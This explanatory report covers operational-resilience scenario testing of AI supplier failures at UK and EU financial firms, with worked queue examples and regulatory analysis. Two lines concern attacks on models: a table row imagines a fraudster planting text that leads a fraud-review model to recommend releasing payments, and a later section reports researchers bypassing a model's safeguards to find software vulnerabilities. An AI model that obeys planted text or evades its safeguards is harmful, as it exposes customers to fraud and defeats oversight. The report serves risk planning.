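# Severe but Plausible Scenario Testing of AI Provider and Model Failures

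## What is a severe but plausible scenario test, and where does AI come into it?

In a severe but plausible scenario test, a bank, insurer or other financial firm assumes that something it relies on has failed, and works out whether its most important services would survive without serious harm to customers or markets. UK rules have required these tests since March 2022, and EU law contains a similar duty. Typical scenarios include cyberattacks, data-centre failures and the loss of a supplier. AI adds others, such as a model supplier going offline, an update making a model worse, or many firms that use the same model having problems on the same day.

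Two regulators write the UK rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. Both sets of rules start from the *important business service*, a service whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten markets or the firm. The firm sets an *impact tolerance* for each of these services, which is the maximum disruption it will accept, usually including a length of time.

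### The test, step by step

Suppose a bank's customers send payments from their current accounts, and its software holds any payment that looks like fraud. (The numbers that follow are invented.) A language model then reads the customer's recent transactions and messages and drafts a recommendation, and a member of staff releases or refuses the payment. The model comes from a *foundation-model provider*, a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model on which other firms build their systems.

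The bank begins by naming the service, which here is "sending a payment". The PRA's supervisory statement *Operational resilience* (SS1/21) describes a business service as a specific outcome for an identifiable user outside the firm. Payments cannot go out without the fraud-review team, so the team is part of the chain that the bank has to keep working. But it is not itself an important business service, because its users are inside the bank.

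Next, the firm sets a tolerance. The PRA requires every tolerance to include a measure of time and suggests adding volume or value where that helps. Firms set the limit by assuming that a disruption has already happened, whatever its cause or likelihood. Suppose the bank decides that no legitimate payment should wait more than 24 hours.

The bank then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service depends on. For the held payments, these include the screening software, the model, the provider, the cloud region that hosts the model, the customer records and the reviewers.

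Now the bank assumes a failure, such as losing the model for 48 hours, and estimates the effects. The software holds 10,000 payments a day, spread evenly around the clock. Reviewers can clear 12,000 a day with the model's drafts but only 4,000 without them, so the queue grows by 6,000 a day during the outage. A payment held 16 hours into the outage has 4,000 others ahead of it, a full day's work, and reaches the 24-hour limit at hour 40. In general, if *a* payments arrive each day, staff clear *m* of them by hand, and the tolerance is *L* hours, the breach comes after *L* × *a* ÷ (*a* − *m*) hours. The bank would stay within its tolerance during an outage of a day and a half, but it fails the 48-hour test.

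The last step is to fix what failed. Having 50% more reviewers trained and on call would raise the manual rate to 6,000 a day and move the breach to hour 60, 12 hours after the outage ends. At month-end, though, the software holds 12,000 payments a day, and the breach would come at hour 48, just as the outage ends. This is why the FCA, in its handbook chapter *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, asks firms to set tolerances with peak demand in mind. It also requires them to test again after making improvements.

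The result depends heavily on one input, the 4,000 payments a day that people can clear without the model. A bank whose staff have worked with the model for two years may be guessing at that number.

Measuring only time also misses a class of AI failure. Suppose the model stays online but starts recommending the release of fraudulent payments. No queue forms, and every payment goes out within 24 hours. This is *silent degradation*, a fall in the quality of a model's outputs while the service still appears to be working. SS1/21 covers this in principle. The PRA considers a service to be outside its tolerance if it keeps running without sufficient integrity, and firms should test recovery from failures of integrity as well as availability. Our bank therefore needs a second measure, such as the value of fraudulent payments released before anyone notices. It may also need to switch off the model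 and accept the queue, since SS1/21 recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it.

### What the rules require

In the UK, the PRA's *Scenario Testing* rules require firms to test regularly whether they can stay within each impact tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption, using adverse circumstances "of varying nature, severity and duration" that suit their business. The FCA's *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* imposes the same duty in nearly the same words, and requires a written testing plan and a lessons-learned exercise after each test or real disruption. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

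Neither regulator prescribes a scenario. SS1/21 suggests that firms draw on past incidents and near misses, and make tests harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer. Firms should include some scenarios in which they expect to fail, because the PRA wants boards to know their firm's limits and be able to defend them. It does not expect firms to withstand events that are implausible or more than severe.

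The PRA expects firms to remain within tolerance whether or not a third party helps to deliver the service. Under FCA guidance, a firm that relies on a supplier's own tests should check that the methods and scenarios are suitable, and it remains "ultimately responsible" for the tests' quality and accuracy. However, the PRA accepts in SS1/21 that rapid technological change may be a reason why a firm cannot yet stay within a tolerance, since resilience takes time to build. Firms that use AI might try to invoke this concession.

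In the EU, the duty comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Its counterpart to the UK's important business service is the "critical or important function", and its rules focus on information and communication technology (ICT). Article 11 requires firms to test their ICT continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and switchovers to backup capacity among the scenarios. Article 24 also requires yearly tests of every ICT system that supports such a function. The phrase "severe but plausible" appears in the detailed standards under the act, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which also bring suppliers' ICT services into the tests where relevant. On an ordinary reading, those services include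 hosted AI models.

The texts differ on when a change obliges a firm to test again, which matters for AI. The FCA's rule refers to material changes in the firm's business, its important services or its tolerances. A provider that replaces one model version with another does not obviously change any of these. SS1/21 ties the frequency of testing to material changes in the resources behind a service, and DORA refers to changes in the systems themselves, so both fit a model update better. A UK firm that applied only the literal wording of the FCA rule could probably skip new tests for many updates, although it would still have to test "on a regular basis".

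The FCA also lists, in guidance rather than a rule, five kinds of disruption that firms should consider. The list predates the spread of language models and does not mention AI, but each item has an AI counterpart.

| Disruption on the FCA's list | An AI failure of that kind | In the payments example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data | False or hostile text enters the records that a model reads | A fraudster plants wording that leads the model to recommend release |
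| Unavailability of facilities or key people | The people who would take over from the model are missing | Too few reviewers can judge a held payment unaided |
| Unavailability of critical third-party services | The provider goes offline or withdraws the model | The drafts stop and the queue grows |
| Disruption to other market participants | Other firms that use the same model fail at the same time | Several banks delay payments to one another's customers |
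| Loss or reduced provision of underlying technology | The provider limits usage, or only a weaker model remains | Reviewers get fewer drafts, or poorer ones |

The faulty update fits this list least well. A model that answers promptly but wrongly is neither unavailable nor, in the usual sense, corrupted data. "Reduced provision" of technology comes closest. A firm that used the five items as a checklist could cover all of them and never test a bad update. The PRA's sentence about integrity gives firms a stronger reason to test one than the list does.

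### Neighbouring tests

Banks already run capital stress tests, which use an economic scenario such as a deep recession with falling house prices. The bank calculates its losses and how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) would remain, expressed as a ratio. An operational test instead measures disruption in hours, payments or customers affected. Capital does not help a bank work through a backlog of payments, so a bank with plenty of it can still leave 10,000 people waiting for their money.

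Scenario testing also differs from accuracy testing, in which the bank runs the model on past payments with known outcomes and counts its mistakes. Accuracy testing helps the bank choose a model and spot a bad update, but even a model with a perfect score is no use on a day when the bank cannot reach it. A mediocre model may not threaten any tolerance if reviewers catch its errors in time. Accuracy is therefore one input to the scenario test, which examines how errors affect the service.

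What an exercise can reveal also depends on who runs it. A firm testing alone can examine its own systems and measure itself against its own tolerances, but it has to assume how everyone else will behave. Our bank might plan to hire temporary reviewers, or to move its work to a second AI provider, without knowing that ten other banks plan to use the same agency or the same spare capacity. A sector exercise puts many firms into one scenario and can expose these conflicts, along with confusion over who tells whom what, but it usually examines each firm's systems in less detail. A central bank can set a common scenario, collect the firms' answers and judge the effect on the whole financial system. It may also apply a different limit, because a delay that each bank finds tolerable may not be tolerable when all of them have it at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, for example,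 can set its own impact tolerances for services that matter to the wider economy.

### Three routes to the same model

A firm can test the loss of a model only if it knows it uses that model, and it can come to depend on one in three main ways.

The simplest arrangement is a direct contract, in which the bank pays a foundation-model provider and sends its requests straight to the provider's systems. The bank knows the supplier's name, probably knows the model version, and can read and negotiate the terms.

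In another arrangement, the AI is part of a supplier's software. For example, a bank buys a fraud-screening product that sends requests to a model the software company has chosen. The bank may have no contract with the model's maker and may not hear when the software company changes models. In April 2026 the FCA published findings from its work with around 140 firms during 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the regulator called it a "challenge" for firms to judge whether suppliers' AI activities fit the firms' own risk frameworks.

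The remaining route is through a cloud company, which hosts its own or other developers' models alongside the computing and storage that the bank already rents. This is convenient, but it exposes the bank to two possible failures through one account. The bank loses the model if the cloud region goes down, and also if the developer withdraws the model, even when the cloud is working normally.

All three routes can lead to the same model. Suppose our bank uses a model directly to review payments, and keeps a second product from a software company as its *fallback*, meaning whatever carries the work when the usual model is unavailable or untrusted. If that product calls the same model through a cloud service, the bank has a single point of failure even though it pays for the two separately. To see this, the bank has to map its dependencies down to the named model, and ideally the version. The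 UK rules support this, though they don't mention AI. The FCA expects a firm to understand the technology and information behind a supplier's service well enough to find its weak points, and the PRA expects firms to look at the supplier's own subcontractors too.

Getting that far down is hard in practice. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a February meeting of a forum on AI in finance, record members' concern that vendors often change their products at short notice and that firms have limited control over these changes. Members saw these dependencies as a possible source of correlated risk, since one vendor's change can affect many firms at once. The consortium is working with an industry resilience group to make the layers of the AI supply chain, such as hardware, cloud and data, easier to see. Some participants in discussions described in the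 Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) thought that replacing a provider could also become harder as firms embed models in agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks in several steps) across their core processes.

### How much do firms depend on outside AI?

The best recent measure for the UK is the Bank of England's survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October and the fourth in a series. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated as highly material. In 2024, the third-party share of highly material systems was 35%.

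So the systems that matter most to firms are more likely than the rest to come from third parties. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that about 7% of all systems are high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024, although their absolute number rose. These figures imply that third-party high-materiality systems make up just under 4% of all reported systems, and that their number grew by at least half in two years. Some or all of that growth may come from a larger sample, since the 2024 survey covered 118 firms.

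The survey's 53% figure has several limitations. Participation was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted while the survey was open, so the respondents are not a random sample. The regulators warned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years. The figure counts systems, not firms, and the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so a few large institutions can shift the percentage. Firms also judged materiality for themselves. A "third-party" system does not necessarily contain a foundation model, since generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems.

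DIGIT reported that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and compute relationships. This figure doesn't show how much work runs through each relationship, and it doesn't measure the market for models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) separated the layers and found that the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. Models looked much less concentrated than cloud, but a count of direct suppliers can miss cases where several software companies build on the same model.

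The Treasury has so far designated four companies as *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. They are the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four sell cloud services, and none mainly develops AI models. Designation gives the supplier duties, which a later section covers, but does not relieve financial firms of their own.

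For scenario testing, the most worrying finding is that only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves. Wraight also reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Some firms seem to have both the knowledge and the contracts, since 24% and 81% add up to more than 100%. For the others, a contract may promise notice of changes or compensation after an outage, but the payments bank will not learn from it how many held payments its reviewers can clear by hand, or whether its fallback runs on the model that has just failed.

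## How are the scenarios chosen?

Firms have to write their own scenarios, and most start from a past failure. In March 2026 the FCA pointed to the previous year's outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as severe but plausible events that firms should consider in their tests.

A firm's own incidents can be more useful than famous ones because the firm has records of them. Chanon, Habahbeh and colleagues (2025), in *Operational resilience in the UK financial sector*, recommend checking experts' judgement against data on incidents, losses and near misses, and adding news from outside. Suppose the payments bank from the previous section once lost its model for 50 minutes. No payment came near the 24-hour limit, so the outage got little attention. But the bank can see from its logs how fast reviewers worked without the model's drafts, which it had previously guessed. It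 can now write a 48-hour version of the outage with a better estimate, though reviewers may not be able to keep up that pace for two days.

Scenarios also come from the map of people, systems and suppliers behind a service. If the bank's main tool and its fallback both call the same model, a scenario in which one supplier fails is too easy, and the bank should test the loss of the model itself. This only works if the map is good. According to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), the FCA found that some firms' maps still focused too much on IT, and warned that gaps around third parties can hide weaknesses.

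Firms also use threat intelligence, which is information about who might attack them and how. It suits cyberattacks better than most AI failures, since there is no attacker when a provider runs out of money or releases a bad update. To find those scenarios, firms also have to follow commercial and political news.

### Shared libraries

The UK's main shared collection of scenarios is the Dynamic Scenario Library of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England runs in partnership with the trade body UK Finance. UK Finance describes the library as the industry's guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing. CMORG also uses it for a register of the sector's main operational risks. In the May 2025 edition, the group added six threats and raised the priority of eight others. That edition's priorities included generative AI and dependence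 on a small number of technology and data providers.

CMORG has published two AI scenarios. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that both are cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. CMORG doesn't appear to have since announced one about the failure of an AI supplier. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the group's discussion of new AI models in April 2026 was also about cybersecurity. A bank that took its AI scenarios only from these two would prepare for attackers who use AI, but not for a failure of its own AI.

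A larger library belongs to ORX, an association through which banks and insurers share information about operational risk. Subscribers contribute anonymised scenarios every year in return for access, and the 2025 edition holds 1,487 scenarios from more than 75 firms. ORX is condensing these into a smaller set, the *Reference Scenario Portfolio*, which so far has 106 worked examples, each setting out the causes, controls and impacts of one kind of event. ORX treats "model" and "third party" as separate categories. A provider's faulty update belongs in both, so a firm that looked under only one could miss part of the problem. Only subscribers can see the scenarios, and ORX has not said publicly how many involve a foundation model.

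Anyone can read the library in the Investment Association's *Operational resilience: severe but plausible scenarios* (2024), which 14 investment firms helped to write. It gives most scenarios a short and a long duration. The group thought that anything below the short one might not be severe enough, and anything above the long one might start to stretch plausibility. The library has no entry for an AI model, but a provider's outage could fit at least three of the existing ones:

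| Entry in the library | Short duration | Long duration | The payments bank, which breaches at hour 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of a systemic technology provider | 12 hours | 24 hours | Passes both |
| Loss of a non-systemic technology provider | 24 hours | 48 hours | Passes the short test, fails the long one |
| Complete loss of a single technology | 48 hours | 120 hours | Fails both |

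So the bank could pass or fail depending on which entry it picked. The more important kind of provider also gets the shorter outage, which seems odd at first. Perhaps the group expected the largest providers to recover fastest, which is reasonable for a technical fault but not for a model that someone has deliberately withdrawn.

Scenario libraries save work and help a firm spot what it has overlooked. But they contain scenarios that firms have already thought of, and if banks all copy the same entries, they will share the same gaps.

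### What an AI scenario has to specify

"The AI fails" is too vague to test, so the designer has to decide what is lost, which could be one model, everything from one provider, or a cloud platform that hosts several providers' models. If a developer withdraws one model, the bank may be able to use an older one from the same developer, but a cloud failure could take away both.

The loss can also be partial. In October 2025, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium listed capacity constraints among the main risks, and a provider short of capacity might ration service to its customers. If the bank's reviewers had drafts for only half of each shift, they could clear about 8,000 payments a day, and the bank would last until hour 120 instead of hour 40.

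The amount of notice matters because finding extra reviewers takes time. With a week's warning, the bank might bring in the extra reviewers who would delay the breach until hour 60. The Investment Association's group recommends testing both sudden events and "slow burn" ones such as Covid-19, which UK firms could see coming months ahead. A model retirement that the provider announces in advance is a slow-burn event. The timing of the failure matters too. At the month-end peak, the original team of reviewers would reach the limit at hour 36.

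Staff notice an outage within minutes, but a bad update may go undetected for weeks. The designer of a bad-update scenario therefore has to set both when the fault begins and when somebody finds it.

A designer can start from market surveys to decide how many firms a scenario affects. In a survey from October 2025 to January 2026, reported by PYMNTS, 76% of financial institutions relied on OpenAI. Across all respondents, just over half used Google's models and slightly more than a third used Anthropic's. These figures probably overstate the damage from any one failure, because many firms use several providers and may not use them for important services.

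Finally, the designer has to decide which substitutes remain available in the scenario. An October 2025 report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested indicators that authorities could use to judge how easily firms can replace an AI supplier. As the FSB pointed out, generative AI has a supply chain with several layers, so a substitute at one layer may still share a supplier at another. Members of the Bank of England's consortium said in June 2026 that a survey of their professional network had found limited alternatives for models and computing power. Even an available model may not be a working substitute, because tools built on one language model may not work on another, as one specialist told ISMS.online in *Anthropic's suspension is a wake-up call for AI supplier risk*.

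The table below shows these choices for the payments bank. All values are illustrative except the nine days. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for that long by 21 June 2026, after a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw them worldwide.

| Choice | A provider disappears | A model gets worse after an update | Many firms fail together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
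| What is lost | All of one provider's models | The accuracy of one model, which stays online | One model that many firms use, directly or inside other software |
| Notice | None | None, and the bank doesn't know about the update | None |
| Duration | 48 hours, then nine days in a harder version | Three weeks until someone notices, then two days to restore the old version | 48 hours, with a slow recovery as firms reconnect |
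| Timing | Month-end | An ordinary week | Month-end, during heavy trading |
| Visible? | At once | No | An outage is; shared errors may not be |
| Firms hit | The bank alone | The bank assumes it is alone, perhaps wrongly | Between a third and three-quarters of banks |
| Substitutes | A second provider works after a day of switching | The old version, if the provider still offers it | The second provider is overloaded and temporary reviewers are already booked |

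### The dispute over "severe but plausible"

Steven Hine, who works on operational resilience in financial services, thinks firms go wrong by deciding in advance how severe a scenario is. In *Scenario Testing* (2026), he argues that plausibility depends on the conditions a firm tests, and severity on how its systems respond. His example is the loss of an important supplier for 24 hours, which looks moderate on paper. When a firm runs the test properly, however, manual queues grow, approvals stall and staff miss cut-off times. Hine thinks a firm that had labelled the scenario "moderate" would probably not have tested it seriously. If a scenario is labelled "severe", teams may quietly design a test they can pass.

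He also claims that the UK regulators only require firms to remain within their tolerances, and do not require "severe but plausible scenario testing" as a defined activity. The rules don't support this. The FCA's SYSC 15A.5 makes scenario testing a binding duty in its own right, and requires firms to identify circumstances of varying severity before they assess the effects. The PRA likewise expects firms to identify the severe but plausible scenarios they will use. For both regulators, the firm chooses the severity at the start.

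Still, Hine's practical advice holds up, because he uses the word to mean the size of the harm, while the regulators use it to mean the size of the shock, such as how many resources are missing and for how long. A 48-hour outage is the same shock for every bank that uses the model, but it harms only those that can't clear the queue, and a bank won't know whether it is one of them until it runs the test. Hine also warns that firms tend to assume things will stop working rather than degrade. A firm that assumes this would test only the first column of the table.

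Firms must stay within tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario, but regulators also want them to keep raising the severity until they fail. A firm that fails can either admit a weakness or decide that the scenario wasn't plausible. The Investment Association's group called this tension "stretch or comply" and asked the regulators to clarify it. In the meantime, the group suggested writing a baseline scenario and then adding "stress factors" during the test until the service breaks.

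A careful board should write down the baseline, with reasons, before anyone runs the test. A bank that has already recorded a 48-hour outage as plausible will find it harder to decide the outage was implausible after failing at hour 40.

### Working backwards from a breach

*Reverse stress testing* starts from a failure and looks for possible causes. The method comes from financial regulation, where a firm assumes its business has collapsed and asks what could have caused this. The PRA defines that collapse as the point at which the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can't carry on, which may come well before its money runs out. For an important business service, the equivalent starting point is a breached impact tolerance.

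Neither SYSC 15A.5 nor the scenario-testing chapter of SS1/21 uses the term. However, the FCA has advised firms to remove more resources for longer until they find the severity at which they can no longer stay within tolerance, which is the same limit approached from the other direction.

The payments bank breaches its tolerance when a payment waits more than 24 hours. As before, *a* is the number of payments arriving each day, *m* the number that staff can clear by hand each day, and *L* the tolerance in hours. An outage of *D* hours causes a breach if *m* is less than *a* × (1 − *L* ÷ *D*). With 10,000 payments arriving a day, staff would have to clear 5,000 a day by hand to avoid a breach in a 48-hour outage, and about 8,900 in a nine-day outage. They can currently clear 4,000. Extra reviewers could be enough for the shorter outage, but for the longer one the bank probably needs a second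 model or simpler software.

Next, the bank asks what could make the model unavailable for more than 40 hours. Most technical faults would be over by then, but a contract dispute, an insolvency, a security investigation or a government order might last longer.

The same method works for a model that gets worse without anyone noticing. Suppose the bank's second tolerance is £1 million of fraudulent payments, and the held payments include £200,000 of fraud a day. If a faulty update leads reviewers to release a quarter of that fraud, the losses reach the limit after 20 days. The bank then has to work out which of its checks could miss the change for that long.

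Reverse testing also makes it harder for a firm to be complacent. Some firms told the FCA that they could recover from any scenario but did not show that they had tested this properly. Covington reports that the regulator questioned whether their boards had enough assurance to approve the statement. A reverse test can't lead to the conclusion that a firm would recover from any scenario, because it starts by assuming a failure. But it still depends on people being able to think of the causes.

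### Why plausibility is hard to judge for AI

One reason is that the record is so short. A bank may have used a provider for three years and never lost it for more than two days. If longer outages happen at a constant average rate, that record is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about one a year, so the bank has learned very little about the risk.

Providers often replace their models, and a new version can fail in ways the old one didn't, so even this short record of incidents may describe a model that no longer exists. In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's consortium discussed how little firms can see of a model's design, performance changes and update schedule. A bank may not know which version its past incidents relate to.

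Political causes are harder still, because past outages give little guide to them. Pivot Point Security (2026), a security consultancy, notes that traditional planning treats supplier failures as technical and temporary, whereas a government or provider can decide to withdraw a model that works properly. Before June 2026, a bank that chose its scenarios from past AI outages would probably not have included such a withdrawal. UK Finance warns that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could have a similar effect, disrupting many firms at once.

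The FCA accepts that scenarios that once seemed implausible may now be more likely. It leaves firms to decide which ones, and some members of the Investment Association's group have written their own definitions of plausibility. For AI, it makes more sense to base the definition on how a failure could happen than on past incidents. If someone can switch off a model and the bank cannot prevent it, the bank should treat the loss of that model as plausible even if it has never happened.

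### Should firms estimate the probability?

In *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview, Patrick Naim and Nedim Baruh argue for quantifying scenarios. Naim runs the risk-modelling company Elseware, and Baruh heads operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase. In Naim's approach, a scenario has an exposure (the resources that an event could affect), a probability that the event occurs, and a cost if it does. An expert might put the chance of an attack that disrupts services for more than four hours at 5%. Colleagues can then look for evidence against that figure and check that the evidence concerns the same event. A report of hundreds of attacks, for example, is weak evidence of how many last longer than four hours.

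Naim warns against false precision and prefers reasonable orders of magnitude. Baruh acknowledges that it is hard to show that a judgement is robust when the event is rarely observed.

The PRA does not expect firms to spend much time on relative probabilities, because impact tolerances already assume that a disruption has occurred. According to UK Finance, CMORG similarly treats every risk in its register as severe but plausible without estimating its likelihood. A good argument for doing the same with AI is that the estimates would be so uncertain that a firm could easily choose a low one to avoid an inconvenient test. The payments bank's queue would also grow at the same rate whether a fire or a lawsuit made the model unavailable.

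The cause does affect which substitutes are available, though. After a fire at one provider's data centre, another provider should still work. If a government restricts foreign access to advanced models, every provider in that country may become unavailable. The Investment Association's group makes the same point about staff, saying that if a team is absent through illness, the firm should ask which other teams might catch it. The bank should therefore assume the loss first, then check which of its fallbacks each of several possible causes would remove.

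Probabilities are more useful afterwards, when the bank decides what to fix first. Suppose extra reviewers cost £200,000 a year and would prevent a breach costing £4 million. They pay for themselves if the chance of such an outage is above 5% a year. The bank doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 30%, and it can't show from three years of experience that the figure is below 5%. But even a convincing estimate of 1% would not excuse the bank from the test, since the rules require it to stay within tolerance in a plausible disruption, however unlikely.

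## What happens when a provider or its best model disappears?

The clearest example so far is the US government order of June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time (10:21 pm on a Friday in London), Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models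 off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, as Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models on general sale could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to find and fix security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

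The controls lasted 18 days, twice as long as the nine-day loss in the harder version of the payments bank's scenario, and most customers were without the models for about 19 days. The bank's staff can clear 4,000 of the 10,000 payments that arrive each day. To get through an 18-day loss without holding any payment for more than 24 hours, they would have to clear more than 9,400 a day.

Anthropic's direct customers had Fable 5 back on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) described Amazon as still working on restoring access that week. Anthropic had also added a stricter safety filter, which flags more harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. The terms had changed too, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that standard enterprise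 accounts would need to buy usage credits. A firm in this position should test the returning model as it would a new version, which adds days to the scenario.

This case is weak evidence about deep dependence, because the models had been on sale for only three days. The research firm Gartner (2026) thought this limited the immediate effect on organisations. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) described teams that had spent the week building Fable 5 into automated work and then got error messages. But those teams had been using something else a week earlier and could probably go back to it. Losing a model would be much harder after two years, when the people who used to do the work have left. The case is better evidence that a sudden withdrawal with no return date is plausible.

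### How other losses compare

Ordinary outages are far shorter than the 19-day June withdrawal of Fable 5. In early September 2026, OpenAI's published uptime for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days was 99.64%, and Anthropic's for claude.ai was 99.4%. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converted these figures into about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. Those 90 days included the whole withdrawal, but Anthropic's figure didn't count it as downtime because the website still worked with other models. A bank that based its worst case on uptime figures would overlook the loss of the particular model it uses.

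The providers' own incident reports give a better idea of what goes wrong. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI lost some of its model capacity for half an hour after an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions all at once (OpenAI, 2026). A failure at a supplier can take longer to fix. On 23 July, botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in one region (OpenAI, 2026). Service came back after three and a half hours, but the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks then disrupted traffic again, and the whole incident lasted nearly seven hours.

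Two days later, an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI broke logins and other functions during two separate periods. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days. Such clustering is a problem for estimates like the one in the previous section, which assumed a constant average rate of outages. It also means a second outage can begin before a firm has cleared the backlog from the first.

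News reports can overstate how many providers failed at once. *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (Moorhouse, 2026) reported that all the major AI services were suffering outages on 20 April 2026, citing Downdetector, which collects users' complaints. The providers' records don't support this. OpenAI had an outage from 14:18 to 16:00 UTC (OpenAI, 2026), but Claude's logged incident that day had ended almost seven hours before OpenAI's began (Pingoru, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 error spike*, 2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* (2026) found only minor spikes in complaints about Claude and Gemini. Scenario designers should therefore treat the 20 April outage as an example of one provider failing, not three.

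The same caution applies to a trend in Downdetector's data. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), the number of days with very high complaints about AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The platforms may well have become less reliable, but people also complain more about tools they have come to need.

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had problems at the same time on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three rarely go down together. Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that the overlap lasted 93 minutes. Some users also complained about Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's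 records.

A customer can also lose a model through a contract dispute while other customers keep it. Kahn reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms for using them. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using the models in government work. How much notice a bank got would depend on its contract, and the bank might see the dispute coming.

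Insolvency is harder to judge because the incidents above include no example of it. A failing provider would probably show warning signs, and an administrator might keep the service running while looking for a buyer. If nobody bought it, the loss would be permanent, and every customer would look for a replacement in the same few weeks.

| How the firm loses the model | Notice | Duration | What probably still works |
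| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary outage | None | Minutes to hours, sometimes with a relapse | Other providers |
| Loss of the underlying cloud | Usually none | Hours (nearly seven on 23 July) | Providers on other clouds, perhaps the same model in another region |
| Government order, as in June | None | 18 days of controls, with no end date at the start | The provider's other models, and rivals' models |
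| Contract termination | Whatever the contract gives | Until the firm settles the dispute, or permanent | Other providers, with little extra demand |
| Insolvency | Perhaps weeks of warning signs | Possibly permanent | Other providers, with heavy extra demand |

### The first day

A hypothetical insurer receives 6,000 claims a day, spread evenly around the clock. (These numbers are also invented.) A model settles 5,000 of them and staff settle the other 1,000. The insurer's tolerance is 10,000 unresolved claims. At 9 am on a Monday the model stops responding, and nobody at the insurer knows why or how long the outage will last.

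The insurer should use its own logs to detect an outage, because a provider's public notice comes later. Claude's outage on 28 April 2026 began at 17:34 UTC, and Anthropic posted its first notice seven minutes later (*Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, 2026). Error messages can also mislead engineers. During an incident on 2 June, OpenAI (2026) wrongly rejected requests to Codex, its coding tool, with an error code that normally means the customer has sent too many requests. An engineer who saw that code might spend the first hour checking the insurer's own usage.

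By 9:30 somebody has to decide whether to switch. Each hour without the model adds about 210 claims to the queue, so waiting until noon would use up only 6% of the tolerance. The insurer can wait out most ordinary outages, though a service that answers customers in real time could not. But at 9:30 the insurer can't tell a two-hour outage from an 18-day one unless the provider has explained the cause.

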